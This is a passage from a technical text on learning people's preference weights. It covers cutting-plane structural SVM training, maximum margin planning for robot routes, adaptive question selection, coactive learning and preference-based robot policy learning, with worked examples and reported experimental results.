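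Margin rescaling makes it easier to find the most violated constraint. In situation i, that constraint belongs to the alternative y that maximizes Δ(xᵢ, y) − w·dᵢ(y). If the features and the loss are both sums over the parts of a plan, so is this quantity, and the algorithm that finds the best plan can usually find the worst violation too. Slack rescaling requires maximizing the product Δ(xᵢ, y)(1 − w·dᵢ(y)), which is not such a sum.

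The right search algorithm depends on the kind of plan. A parser can search grammatical trees, and a shortest-path algorithm can search routes. *Structured Learning Modulo Theories* (Teso, Sebastiani and Passerini, 2014) deals with designing new objects that mix yes-or-no choices with measurements, such as layouts in which certain blocks have to touch. It uses a solver that optimizes under logical and numerical conditions together. The solver finds the violated constraints during training and afterwards produces the new design.

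### Adding constraints only when they fail

The cutting plane method keeps a short list of constraints, called the working set, and adds to it only when the current weights violate something. The version with one slack per example works as follows:

1. Start with an empty working set, w = 0 and every slack at zero.
2. For the next situation i, find the alternative y with the largest Δ(xᵢ, y) − w·dᵢ(y).
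3. If this value exceeds ξᵢ by more than a small tolerance ε, add the constraint for y to the working set and solve the quadratic program again, using only the working set.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop after a full pass through the situations that adds nothing.

When the loop stops, every constraint holds to within ε, including the billions we never wrote down. The objective is also within Cε of the full program's optimum. This is because a program with fewer constraints has a minimum at or below that of the full program, and raising every slack by ε would satisfy the full program while adding only Cε to the objective.

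For the three flats A, B and C, which the person ranks in that order, each comparison has one alternative and a loss of 1. We set the slack penalty C high enough that the solution uses no slack. At w = (0, 0) every gap is 0, so the constraint for A over B fails and we add it to the working set. Solving with that constraint alone gives w = (0.4, −0.2). These weights violate the constraint for B over C, so we add it, and the solution becomes w = (1, 1). The next pass finds no violation, so the method stops without adding the constraint for A over C.

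The order in which we check the constraints affects the amount of work but not the solution. If we start with A over C, the weights go through (0.5, 0.5) and (2/3, 1/3) before they reach (1, 1), and the working set ends up including the constraint for A over C, which has no influence on the solution.

With one slack per example, the working set tends to grow with the data, and so does the quadratic program that we have to solve again and again. Joachims and colleagues avoid this by using a single slack ξ for the whole data set. Each constraint now picks one alternative from every situation and averages over them:

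(1/n) Σ w·dᵢ(yᵢ) ≥ (1/n) Σ Δ(xᵢ, yᵢ) − ξ.

A situation may also contribute the expert's own plan, which adds zero to both sides. For plain comparisons, each constraint therefore corresponds to a subset of the comparisons, and *Functional Aggregate Queries with Additive Inequalities* (2018) gives 2ⁿ constraints for the equivalent problem of sorting n examples into two classes. Despite their number, the worst combination is easy to find, because we can pick the worst alternative in each situation separately. Its average shortfall equals the average of the separate slacks, so the two programs have the same solution. In each round, the method solves the program over the working set, finds the worst alternative in each situation, and adds one averaged constraint. It stops when that constraint's shortfall exceeds the current ξ by at most ε.

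On the three flats, the first constraint averages all three comparisons and gives w = (0.75, 0.75). Only A over B and B over C still have gaps below 1, so the second constraint contains just those two. It gives w = (1, 1), and the method stops.

### Why the number of rounds need not grow

Every new constraint raises the minimum of the working program. Joachims and colleagues prove that a constraint violated by more than ε raises it by at least the smaller of Cε/2 and ε²/(8R²), where R is the length of the longest difference vector. The minimum also has a ceiling. Zero weights with a slack of Δₘₐₓ, the largest possible loss, satisfy every constraint at a cost of CΔₘₐₓ. A quantity that rises by a fixed amount each time and cannot pass a fixed ceiling can only rise a limited number of times. A more careful count gives at most

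⌈log₂(Δₘₐₓ/(4R²C))⌉ + ⌈16R²C/ε⌉

rounds, where the brackets mean rounding up. The number of examples n does not appear. Each round still has to search all n examples, so the total time grows in proportion to n.

The bound is usually far too high. For the three flats with C = 3 and ε = 0.01, it allows about 24,000 rounds, but the method needs only two constraints. The bound also assumes that C, the weight on the average slack, stays fixed. If we fix the weight on each comparison's slack while the archive grows, C grows with n and so does the bound. Joachims and colleagues checked whether this matters by choosing the C that predicted best for each data set size, and the running times grew in much the same way as with a fixed C.

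They also compared the two versions on three tasks:

| Task | Training examples | Hours with one slack in all | Hours with one slack per example | Constraints that determine the solution (one slack in all / one per example) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting into seven classes | 522,911 | 1.05 | 1,180.56 | 98 / 334,524 |
| Labeling parts of speech | 35,531 | 0.90 | 177.00 | 139 / 83,126 |
| Drawing grammatical trees | 9,780 | 2.90 | 8.52 | 70 / 12,890 |

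Most of the time saved comes from solving smaller quadratic programs. In the seven-class task, the version with one slack per example spent over 99% of its time solving quadratic programs. The gain is smallest for grammatical trees because the parser takes up 98% of the time there. In that case, it helps to store the last ten alternatives found for each sentence and check them for violations before running the parser again.

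The single slack also speeds up ordinary two-class classification, which has the same form as learning from separate comparisons. Training on 804,414 news articles took 58 seconds, compared with about five and a half hours for SVM-light, a widely used program at the time.

Searching the whole data set before every update is still wasteful when the data set is very large. *Fast and Scalable Structural SVM with Slack Rescaling* (2015) argues that methods which update the weights after each example are typically preferable at that scale, because each step takes very little computation and the number of steps is of the same order. Joachims and colleagues agree that these methods are competitive in speed, but note that it is less clear when to stop them. The cutting plane method provides a measure of how far its current solution is from the optimum.

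### Counting pairs instead of visiting them

For a long ranking, even one round is expensive if we have to visit every pair. Airola and colleagues avoid this by counting. Their method is a cutting plane method with a single slack, in which each new constraint is a flat surface that touches the average hinge loss at the current weights and lies below it everywhere else. To build that surface, we need only the loss and its slope at the current w. (The hinge loss has kinks where several slopes are possible. Any of them will do, and the general name for such a slope is a subgradient.)

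Write uᵢ for the current utility of option i. For each option, count two things:

- aᵢ, the number of options that the person ranks above i but whose utility is not at least 1 higher;
- bᵢ, the number of options that the person ranks below i but whose utility is not at least 1 lower.

A pair that falls short, with i as the worse option and j as the better one, has a hinge loss of 1 + uᵢ − uⱼ. So uᵢ enters the total with a plus sign aᵢ times and with a minus sign bᵢ times. Adding everything up gives

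total loss = Σ [(aᵢ − bᵢ)uᵢ + aᵢ] and slope = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)φ(xᵢ),

and dividing both by the number of pairs gives the averages. The sums run over m options instead of m(m − 1)/2 pairs.

At w = (0.4, −0.2), flats A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0 and 0.8. A and B are both better than C, but neither has a utility at least 1 higher, so C has a = 2 and b = 0, while A and B each have a = 0 and b = 1. The total loss is −1 − 0 + 2(0.8) + 2 = 2.6, which equals the sum of the separate losses, 1.8 for B over C and 0.8 for A over C. The slope is −A − B + 2C = (0, −3), so the loss falls if we raise the weight on quiet.

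The remaining problem is to find the counts without comparing all pairs. Airola and colleagues sort the options by their current utility and go through them from lowest to highest. At option i, they have a search tree of every option with a utility below uᵢ + 1, ordered by the person's own scores. The count aᵢ is the number of options in the tree with a higher score than option i. A second pass from highest to lowest gives the bᵢ. The tree stays balanced and each branch stores its number of entries, so adding an option or looking up a count takes about log m steps. If an option has s non-zero features on average, one evaluation of the loss and slope takes time proportional to ms + m log m.

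Earlier methods were equally fast only when the scores took few values, such as one to five stars. With m options and r different scores, they needed an extra rm steps, or about m² when nearly every option has its own score.

In their largest test, Airola and colleagues removed one article from a Reuters news collection and scored the others by their similarity to it. With 512,000 articles, one evaluation took 7 seconds with the tree and 46 minutes when the program visited every pair. Complete training took 18 minutes with the tree, 122 hours without it, and 83 hours with SVM-rank, an existing program for the same task. A third program, which stored all the pairs in memory, could not handle more than 8,000 articles. Using the tree does not reduce accuracy, because its counts are exact and both versions of the program reach the same weights.

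Counting works when the person has scored or ranked all the options, or has ranked them within separate groups such as the results of one search. An archive of scattered pairs has no such order, but it contains only as many pairs as the person gave answers. *A Log-linear Gradient Descent Algorithm for Unbalanced Binary Classification* (2023) gives a similar shortcut for the squared penalty, computing the squared hinge loss over all pairs from two classes in time proportional to n log n.

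### When the alternatives are routes

Robots that drive outdoors usually plan with a cost map, which assigns a cost to every cell of the terrain, and take the lowest-cost route. Engineers often know which route they want but struggle to set costs that produce it. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) learns the costs from routes that an expert has drawn. A cost is a negative utility, and the cost of a cell is a weighted sum of its features, such as slope and vegetation. The expert's route must cost less than every other route by a margin that grows with Δ. A natural choice for Δ is the number of cells on the other route that the expert did not visit.

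An ordinary route planner can find the most violated constraint. We lower the cost of every cell that the expert avoided, by 1 in the simplest case, and the planner finds the lowest-cost route on the altered map. Suppose the expert drives around a field over six cells of road, while a shortcut uses one of those cells and three cells of grass. If road costs 1 per cell and grass costs 2.5, the expert's route costs 6 and the shortcut 8.5. The planner would already choose the expert's route on the original map, but the difference is only 2.5 and the required margin is 3, or 1 for each grass cell. On the altered map the shortcut costs 5.5, so the planner returns it and training continues. If the cost of road stays at 1, training has to raise the cost of grass to at least 8/3.

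Ratliff and colleagues show that the whole problem can also fit into one quadratic program, with a number of constraints proportional to the size of the map instead of the number of routes. For large maps, that program is still too big to solve. They use a subgradient method instead, which takes a small step after each search and then forgets the constraint:

1. For each training map, find the cheapest route on the altered map.
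2. Add up the features along the expert's route and along the planned route.
3. Lower the weights of features that the expert's route has more of, raise those that the planned route has more of, and shrink all the weights slightly to keep w short.
4. If any weight has become negative, set it to zero, since fast planners need positive costs.

Step 3 is w ← w − α(f(expert) − f(planned) + λw), where α is the step size and f(expert) and f(planned) are the two feature totals, averaged over the maps. With a small constant α, the weights quickly approach a region around the best solution but may keep moving within it. If α shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the step number, they converge to the best solution, but more slowly.

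The method can also learn while the robot is working, by updating after each route that the expert corrects. If some weight vector w* satisfies every margin, the total loss over n routes grows at most in proportion to ‖w*‖√(n(1 + ln n)). The average loss per route therefore shrinks toward zero, and the size of the map does not appear in the bound.

In their first test, Ratliff and colleagues used colors from a satellite image as features and gave the planner a single example route. In another part of the map, the planner followed roads if the example had followed a road, and kept to the trees if the example had done that. In the second test, the features came from laser readings taken by helicopter. On new terrain, the planned routes often matched the expert's, and those that differed still tended to follow roads rather than cross grass, and avoided buildings.

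Most of this evidence is pictures of routes, but the comparison with two other approaches is informative. In the first, a classifier predicted the expert's next move from nearby terrain. It was right 70% to 85% of the time, yet its routes were poor. If errors were independent, a classifier with 85% accuracy would get twenty moves in a row right only 4% of the time. In the second, a trainer labeled regions by hand as low, medium or high cost. The trainer had already seen the cost maps learned by maximum margin planning, and the resulting map looked sensible, but the routes were still clearly worse. The route depends only on the ratios between costs, and these can be wrong even when the map looks right.

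In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell later replaced the weighted sum with nonlinear costs, partly because good linear features are hard to design. They also found the original method sensitive to the scale of the features, the same problem with units that the ranking program has. Their tests included a four-legged robot and an off-road vehicle that drove hundreds of kilometers on its own.

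Maximum margin planning still takes little computation because it only needs a planner, but it is now less favored than methods that treat a person's route as a random choice in which better routes are more likely. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) attributes this to the margin method's difficulty with noisy real-world data. On car trips in a set of metropolitan areas, with a linear utility, the margin method predicted the driver's exact route 42.4% of the time, compared with 45.2% for the leading random-choice method and 42.7% for hand-set penalties. With a sparse linear utility, the gap between the margin and random-choice methods was smaller, at 48.5% against 49.2%. Much of the accuracy therefore depends on the features.

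### When the search misses a violation

The guarantees of the cutting plane method depend on finding the worst violation every time. For many kinds of plans no fast exact search is known, and an approximate one can end training too early. Suppose the search for the three flats never checks B against C. Training then uses only the other two constraints and stops at w = (2/3, 1/3). At these weights B and C both have a utility of 4/3, although the person prefers B.

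Finley and Joachims (2008), in *Training Structural SVMs when Exact Inference is Intractable*, studied this problem by assigning sets of labels to news articles, images and other data. The weights covered pairs of labels as well as single ones, so finding the best set exactly meant trying every combination. In their analysis, a search that looks at too few alternatives still finishes in reasonable time, but the final weights may violate constraints it never found. A search that looks at too many includes impossible alternatives, such as a label that half applies to an article. The final weights then satisfy all the real constraints, but the impossible alternatives may push them away from the optimum.

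Loopy belief propagation, an approximate search of the first kind, often got stuck on poor alternatives and found no violation. On the Reuters articles, weights trained with it got 15.8% of labels wrong, the same as a rule that gives every article the same labels. Weights trained with the relaxed search, which allows half-labels, got about 6.4% wrong. Over all six data sets, relaxed and exact training did about equally well, and each was clearly better on two.

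A mild approximation did less harm. When Finley and Joachims deliberately used a search that reached only 90% of the best value, error on the four real data sets stayed within about one percentage point of the error with exact search. But on one artificial data set, it nearly doubled, from 6.9% to 13.2%.

The error also depends on which search the program uses after training. On a set of yeast genes, weights trained with the exact search had an error of 20.2% when the program predicted with the exact search, but 45.9% when it predicted with the relaxed search. Weights trained with the relaxed search had an error of about 20.5% with either search. Training a robot's weights with one planner is therefore risky if the robot will use a different, fast approximate planner in the field.

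The subgradient method is probably less fragile here, because it does not stop when a search finds no violation, and a missed violation causes only one poor step. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues report that it has worked well with approximate searches on large laser-scan classification problems.

### Short archives

None of this is necessary for forty comparisons. We can list all forty constraints and give them to any general-purpose quadratic solver, or solve the dual, which has forty unknowns. Even a full ranking of 40 options, which gives 780 pairs, is a small problem for such a solver. Solving it directly also means we don't have to choose a tolerance or risk a faulty search.

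The number of answers is not always a good guide to the number of constraints, though. A single route drawn on a map has billions of alternatives, and a planner has to search through them. But if the user improves a route that the program proposed, and we record only that the new route is better than the old one, the correction adds one constraint.

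## Choosing the next question to ask

A person will answer only a limited number of questions, and we waste one if we ask about a pair in which one option is better on every feature. A useful question is one that people with different weights would answer differently, even though all their weights fit the answers so far.

### The version space

The version space is the set of weight vectors consistent with every comparison so far. Ge and colleagues begin with all weight vectors whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1. With three features, these vectors form a triangle. With two, they form a line segment on which w₁ runs from 0 to 1 and w₂ = 1 − w₁.

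An answer with difference vector d removes every w for which w·d is negative. For example, suppose three flats, A = (3, 1), B = (1, 2) and C = (2, 0), are scored on space and quiet. Preferring A to B requires 2w₁ − w₂ > 0, so w₁ must be above 1/3. Preferring B to C requires w₁ to be below 2/3. Comparing A with C removes nothing, because A scores higher on both features.

The possible values of w₁ now form a segment from 1/3 to 2/3, and the best next question cuts it in half. A choice between flats (3, 1) and (1, 3) does this, since the answer depends on whether w₁ is above or below 1/2. Ten questions that each halve the segment would shrink it to about a thousandth of its length.

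With m features the version space has m − 1 dimensions, and Ge and colleagues search it one dimension at a time. In each dimension, their algorithm chooses a question that cuts the region in the middle, keeps the half that agrees with the answer, and repeats until the region is at most 2ε/√(m − 1) wide. The true weights then lie in a box, at most ε from its center. If every answer is correct, the search takes on the order of m log(√m/ε) questions. For ten features and ε = 0.05, that is five or six questions in each of nine dimensions, or about 50 in total. Halving ε adds only one question per dimension. If we cannot choose which pairs to ask about, no number of answers guarantees this accuracy.

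A single wrong answer would send the search into the wrong half for good. To guard against this, Ge and colleagues ask each question many times and follow the majority. If the votes are nearly tied, the cut must pass close to the true weights, and the algorithm moves on to the next axis. The number of repeats grows in proportion to 1/(p₀ − ½)², where p₀ is the chance of a correct answer when the two utilities differ by only ε/√(m − 1). (Their theorem gives a total that leaves out the number of distinct questions, but the proof includes it.)

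For a person who follows the Bradley–Terry model, p₀ in the ten-feature example is about 0.504, so the formula requires about 1.6 million repeats of each question for a 95% probability of success. The number is so high partly because the model predicts very erratic answers at this scale. Even when the utility gap is 1, the largest possible, the person answers correctly only 73% of the time. A real person would also remember the previous answer, whereas the proof assumes that repeated answers are independent.

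For each cut, both algorithms need two options whose features differ by exactly the computed amounts. This is possible in a survey, where products can be imaginary and have any features, but an estate agent cannot produce a flat with slightly more space and slightly less quiet on request. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that people may also find invented options hard to interpret.

### Near ties

A simple rule is to ask about existing options with nearly equal estimated utilities. If w is the current estimate and w·d is close to zero, the cut passes close to w. The support vector solution usually lies well inside the version space, so a cut near it tends to leave a good part of the region on each side.

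For each survey question, Chapelle and Harchaoui choose products whose estimated utilities are as close together as possible. They took this rule from active learning, the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm chooses its own training examples. They also suggest favoring products with high estimated utility, since the purpose of such a survey is usually to design the best product rather than to measure every weight.

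Taken literally, the rule can produce poor questions. If the estimated weights on space and quiet are equal, flats (3, 1) and (1, 3) are tied, and so are (2.1, 1.9) and (2, 2). Both pairs cut the version space in the same place. But if the person's true weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the first pair differs in utility by 0.4 and the second by only 0.02, so the answer to the second is nearly random. The rule also doesn't determine which cut to use when there are three or more features, because many cuts pass through the estimate.

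### Cutting across the longest axis

Polyhedral methods choose among these cuts by looking at the shape of the version space, which is a polyhedron because all its sides are flat. According to Toubia and colleagues, the cut should pass through the center, so that both answers are about equally likely, and should be perpendicular to the longest axis. If the region is 0.6 long and 0.1 wide, halving its width leaves weights that can still be about 0.6 apart, while halving its length leaves them at most about 0.3 apart.

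For a choice between two options, the method works as follows:

1. Find the analytic center of the polyhedron, which serves as the current estimate of the weights.
2. Fit an ellipsoid around the polyhedron with the same center, and take the ellipsoid's longest axis.
3. Find the two points where this axis leaves the polyhedron. Both are weight vectors that fit all the answers, but they differ widely from each other.
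4. For each of these two weight vectors, construct the option with the highest utility, subject to a limit on its utility at the center.

The limit in step 4 keeps the two options nearly tied at the current estimate, while the two weight vectors make their features differ. For the three flats, the ends of the version space are (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), and the center is (1/2, 1/2). If scores run from 0 to 3 and the limit is 2, the first end gives flat (3, 1) and the second gives (1, 3). Comparing these two flats is the question that cut the segment in half.

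### Recovering from a wrong answer

The basic polyhedral method treats every answer as correct. Suppose a person's true weight on space is 0.1, but they click on the wrong flat in the first question, which cuts at 0.5. The version space is then the segment from 0.5 to 1. Later answers, all correct, shrink it to 0.5–0.75, then 0.5–0.625, and so on, so the estimate approaches 0.5 rather than 0.1. The method can't detect the mistake, because each question splits the remaining region and either answer leaves part of it.

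Abernethy and colleagues simulated 500 people who each answered 16 questions about products with four attributes. The error of the polyhedral estimates stopped falling after a few questions, but the estimates converged to the true weights when the simulated people made no mistakes.

Their alternative has the same two aims but does not rule out any weights. It uses the squared loss Σ(1 − w·dᵢ)² + λ‖w‖² and measures uncertainty by how flat this loss is around its minimum. If the loss rises steeply when we move w in some direction, the answers have largely settled the weights in that direction. If it hardly rises, they have not. The next difference vector z is the solution to

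minimize zᵀ(ZᵀZ + λI)z subject to z·w = 0 and ‖z‖ = 1,

where Z is again the matrix of past difference vectors and w is the current estimate. The expression to minimize is half the curvature of the loss along z. If earlier pairs of flats differed in space and quiet but never in light, the loss is flattest along light, so the next pair should differ in light.

The condition z·w = 0 makes the two options tie at the current estimate. It also avoids questions about the length of w, which does not affect the ranking. Because z is an eigenvector of a small matrix, a computer can find it almost instantly. A wrong answer adds a squared term to the loss, and later answers can outweigh it.

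This design does not work with the support vector machine itself, because the hinge loss is piecewise linear and has no curvature to measure. Abernethy and colleagues exclude the hinge loss for this reason. We could still choose the questions with the squared loss and fit the final weights with the hinge loss.

Toubia and colleagues describe another remedy, which is to treat each answer as correct with a probability estimated from a pretest. The method then replaces the single polyhedron with a weighted mixture of polyhedra, each based on the assumption that a different subset of the answers is correct. In a study of wine consumers, questions chosen this way did better in three of four panels than a questionnaire based on average tastes in a pretest, and were never significantly worse.

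### When adaptive questions help

Chapelle and Harchaoui tested the near-tie rule on simulated people who each answered 16 questions. Every question offered four products, described by four attributes with four levels each. They compared the rule with random questions and with an orthogonal design, a fixed questionnaire that varies the attributes independently. The table gives the average distance between the true and estimated weights, after normalization.

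| Answers | Tastes | Random questions | Orthogonal design | Adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Varied | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Reliable | Similar | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Unreliable | Varied | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Unreliable | Similar | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Adaptive questions reduced the error by almost a third compared with random ones when answers were reliable and tastes varied. When answers were unreliable and tastes similar, adaptive questions did no better than random ones and worse than the fixed questionnaire. Chapelle and Harchaoui explain that a noisy answer carries little information and also misdirects the next question. Similar tastes further reduce the benefit of adapting, because one well-designed questionnaire then suits everyone.

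Simulations by Abernethy and colleagues, which combined each type of questionnaire with three ways of estimating the weights, show the same pattern. With reliable answers, their method and the polyhedral method beat both fixed questionnaires every time. With unreliable answers, their method beat the polyhedral one in all six comparisons but beat both fixed questionnaires in only three. It did worst against the fixed questionnaires when tastes were also similar.

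They then ran an experiment with 500 members of an online panel, who chose among digital cameras that differed in price, resolution, battery life, zoom and size. Each person answered 16 questions from one of four questionnaires, then made four more choices and ranked six cameras. The robust adaptive questions gave the best predictions on 8 of 12 measures and were never significantly worse than the others. For these results, Abernethy and colleagues estimated the weights with hierarchical Bayes, a statistical method that fits everyone's weights together. The experiment is evidence for their way of choosing questions, but not for fitting each person separately with the squared loss.

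Toubia and colleagues report that adaptive questions help most when the questionnaire is short. In simulations with longer questionnaires, fixed designs covered the range of features well enough to compete with adaptive ones in some settings.

Choosing questions carefully can also help when they don't adapt to earlier answers. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2026) learns a person's taste in generated images as a linear utility over image features. Before the first answer, the method chooses the sets of images that should provide the most information about the weights. This information depends on how likely each image is to win, which is unknown at that point, so the method assumes that all four images in a set are equally likely to win.

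In tests of the method, a language model simulated users with ten different tastes, such as "noir" or "watercolor". The learned weights predicted about 60% of new choices, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy stayed near that level as the training data shrank from 300 choices to 60, but it fell when the questions were random. No people took part, so whether the result applies to them depends on how closely the language model's choices resemble human ones.

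### Options too numerous to list

A shop that builds computers to order may offer hundreds of thousands of valid combinations of parts. SETMARGIN, the method of Teso and colleagues, chooses the next question without listing them. It looks for k weight vectors w¹, …, wᵏ and k options x¹, …, xᵏ at the same time (the superscripts are labels, not powers):

maximize μ − a·(total slack) − b·(sum of all weights) + c·Σ wⁱ·xⁱ

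subject to

- wⁱ·dₕ ≥ μ − ξₕⁱ for every weight vector i and every past comparison h,
- wⁱ·(xⁱ − xʲ) ≥ μ for every two different labels i and j.

All slacks and weights are non-negative, each weight has an upper limit, and each option must be a valid combination of parts. The numbers a, b and c set the importance of each term.

The first set of constraints requires every weight vector to fit the past answers with margin μ, apart from slack. SETMARGIN limits the weights and makes μ as large as possible, rather than fixing the required gap at 1 and shortening w. The second set requires each weight vector to prefer its own option to all the others by the same margin. With k = 2, the cut between x¹ and x² therefore has w¹ on one side and w² on the other, and a large μ tends to make this cut divide the version space evenly. The last term of the objective favors options with high estimated utility,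 so that customers compare computers they might actually buy. The penalty on the sum of the weights pushes many of them to zero, which suits people who care about only a few features.

The options are now unknown as well as the weights, so this is not a quadratic program of the earlier kind. Each option is a list of zeros and ones recording which parts it includes, so wⁱ·xʲ multiplies unknown weights by unknown zeros and ones. Teso and colleagues replace each product of a weight w and a zero-or-one entry x with a new variable p. Let M be the largest weight allowed.

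- Where the program benefits from a large p, they require p ≤ w and p ≤ Mx. If x = 1, p rises to w. If x = 0, p cannot exceed 0.
- Where it benefits from a small p, they require p ≥ 0 and p ≥ w − M(1 − x). If x = 1, p falls only to w. If x = 0, it falls to 0.

All the constraints are now linear, and the objective is linear too because it penalizes the sum of the weights, not their squares. The problem is therefore a mixed integer linear program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Such programs can be very slow to solve in the worst case, but standard solvers can solve many large ones.

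In each round, the customer compares every pair among the k options, and the program runs again with the new answers. After the last round, it runs once more with k = 1 to find the option to recommend.

Teso and colleagues tested SETMARGIN on simulated users, drawing 20 weight vectors from each of four distributions. Two of the distributions gave weight to every feature, and the other two set 80% of the weights to zero. The users answered according to a Bradley–Terry model with an added chance of calling two close options equal. The study compared SETMARGIN with three Bayesian methods, which maintain a probability distribution over the weights and search for the question whose answer should improve the recommendation most.

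On problems with 27 and 256 options, SETMARGIN's recommendations were as good as those of the Bayesian methods when every feature mattered, and it took a fraction of the computing time. When most weights were zero, it also needed fewer questions, partly because it is designed to favor zero weights and the Bayesian methods are not.

Larger sets of options reduced the number of rounds, but a round with four options contains six pairs. Sets of two options (k = 2) were best when measured by the number of pairs. Teso and colleagues also tried sorting the options with fewer comparisons, but the results were worse, probably because one inconsistent answer led to further errors.

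The largest test used a computer shop with 37 processors, eight manufacturers and 16 rules about which parts go together. These allowed more than 700,000 configurations, far too many for the Bayesian methods, which have to list every option. For users who cared about few features, SETMARGIN needed 50 to 70 questions on average to find a computer with a utility within 10% of the best. That is few for so many configurations, but probably more than most shoppers would answer. Teso and colleagues note that a shop could ask considerably fewer questions if it restricted the choice of parts.

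### Letting the user improve the suggestion

So far the program has had to find both options in each question. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) introduced coactive learning, in which the program suggests one option and the user returns a better one, though not necessarily the best. For example, a film service might recommend one film, and the user might browse and rent another. Shivaswamy and Joachims expected the same kind of feedback to be useful for personal robots.

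Their algorithm, the preference perceptron, starts with w = 0. In round t, with situation sₜ (a search query, say), it presents the option xₜ with the highest utility under the current weights wₜ. The user returns x̄ₜ, and the algorithm adds the difference vector to the weights:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + φ(sₜ, x̄ₜ) − φ(sₜ, xₜ).

This update requires no quadratic program or stored archive. If the current weights are (0.5, 0.5) and the user replaces flat (3, 1) with flat (2, 3), the update adds the difference between the flats, (−1, 2), to give new weights of (−0.5, 2.5). One correction can change the weights drastically, and even make a weight negative, but its effect fades as corrections accumulate.

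The performance guarantee depends on how much the user improves each suggestion. Let u be the true utility and xₜ* the best option in round t. The feedback is α-informative, for some α between 0 and 1, if

u(x̄ₜ) − u(xₜ) ≥ α(u(xₜ*) − u(xₜ)) − ξₜ.

Suppose the suggested flat has a utility of 6 and the best one has 10. With α = 0.25 and no slack, the user must return a flat with a utility of at least 7. The slack ξₜ covers rounds in which the user improves the suggestion by less than the required amount or makes it worse. The algorithm does not need to know α.

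If no feature vector is longer than R and the true weights are w*, the average regret over T rounds is at most

(1/(αT)) Σ ξₜ + 2R‖w*‖/(α√T).

The proof uses the length of the learned weights and their dot product with w*. Because xₜ had the highest utility under wₜ, the difference vector's dot product with wₜ is at most zero, so each update raises the squared length by at most 4R². After T rounds, the length is therefore at most 2R√T. The dot product with w* equals the sum of the true improvements the user made. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so this sum is at most 2R√T‖w*‖. By the α-informative condition, it is also at least α times the total regret, minus the total slack. Rearranging and dividing by T gives the bound.

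If the slack is zero, the average regret after T rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. The guarantee covers only the quality of the suggestions, and the weights may remain inaccurate for options that never come up.

They checked whether ordinary behavior provides such feedback using records of 16 students who answered questions with Google. They formed an improved ranking by moving every result a student had clicked to the top. Five human assessors rated the results for relevance, and by their ratings the new ranking was better than the original in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%. In most of the rest, the student had clicked only the first result or nothing, so the ranking did not change. The feedback remained accurate when some students received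 Google's top ten in reverse order.

Shivaswamy and Joachims also compared the perceptron with a ranking support vector machine on a large collection of search results, using simulated users whose feedback did not fit any linear utility exactly. The perceptron had lower regret over most of the run and took about 30 minutes, compared with about 20 hours for the support vector machine. Retraining the support vector machine after every answer would have taken too long, so they retrained it only when the data had grown by 10%. Some of its higher regret may come from outdated weights. With an archive of forty comparisons, retraining after every answer is easy, so this disadvantage disappears.

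Coactive learning requires users to improve an option themselves, which is difficult when most changes break some rule. In *Constructive Preference Elicitation over Hybrid Combinatorial Spaces*, Dragone, Teso and Passerini (2017) therefore let the program compose the options again, but keep the simple update. Their Choice Perceptron shows the user a set of options and asks for the best. It then moves the weights toward the features of the chosen option and away from the average features of the others. The first option in each set has the highest estimated utility. The program picks the rest by balancing high estimated utility against distance from the first, and gives distance less weight in later rounds. If users are more likely to choose better options, the expected average regret again shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, apart from a term for rounds whose answers carry no information on average.

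On the computer shop problem, the Choice Perceptron beat SETMARGIN for simulated users whose weights were spread evenly over a wide range, and it ran faster. When the weights clustered around one value and each question offered two computers, SETMARGIN matched it after about 80 rounds. The Choice Perceptron was also used to plan trips between ten cities, a problem with 127 features on which SETMARGIN would have been too slow to use in a conversation with a user. Sets of three trips led to lower regret than pairs. Sets of four did even better for about 40 rounds and then became much worse, probably because the solver could not find good sets of that size in time. Dragone and colleagues recommend sets of four or five for small options and two or three for large ones, which are also harder for people to compare.

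## Learning from an expert who ranks a robot's behaviour

So far, the program could list or assemble the options it asked about. A robot learning a task has to produce its options by acting, and at first it acts badly.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, wanted to train swarms, large groups of small, unreliable robots. Engineers usually train a robot by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and collects a numerical reward, or by showing it what to do. Neither works well for a swarm. The goal concerns the whole group, so nobody knows what reward a single robot should get, and a person can hardly demonstrate what one robot among many should do. Simulators don't help much either, because the computation they need grows faster than the size of the swarm and real robots differ slightly from one another. But someone who watches two attempts can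 often say which was better.

### The archive loop

A policy is a rule that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. Here it is a small neural network with 121 adjustable numbers. The expert starts by ordering two runs, and then the loop repeats four steps:

1. The robot demonstrates a policy, and the run joins the archive.
2. The expert ranks the run against those already in the archive.
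3. A ranking support vector machine fits the weights w to the whole ranking.
4. The robot generates new policies, tries them without the expert, and picks one to demonstrate next.

Step 3 is the soft-margin program with one constraint for every pair of runs. Step 4 saves the expert's time. In one test, the robot made random changes to its best policy, seven at a time for ten generations, so it tried 70 policies for each one it demonstrated. It scored each run x by

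w·φ(x) + αE(x),

where E(x) measures how much x differs from the most similar run in the archive. If x visits p sensor states that the archived run does not, the archived run visits q that x does not, and they share r, the difference between them is (p + q − r)/√((p + r)(q + r)). Two runs that visit the same states get the lowest value, −1.

The robot needs this second term because the fitted utility does not reward anything new. Akrour and colleagues analyze a row of N states in which the robot starts at the left and the expert prefers runs that get further right. Each state has a feature that equals 1 if the run reached it. Suppose the archive holds runs that reached states 2, 4 and 5. The program then gives states 3 and 4 a weight of 0.5 each, state 5 a weight of 1, and all others zero. State 6 gets zero because no run has reached it, so a run that does has a utility of 2, the same as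 the run that stopped at 5. The exploration term breaks the tie because it is −0.73 for the new run and −1 for the old one. Akrour and colleagues prove that a random change has a probability of at least 1/(2.72N) of producing the policy that goes exactly one state further, and that the robot then demonstrates this policy if α is small enough.

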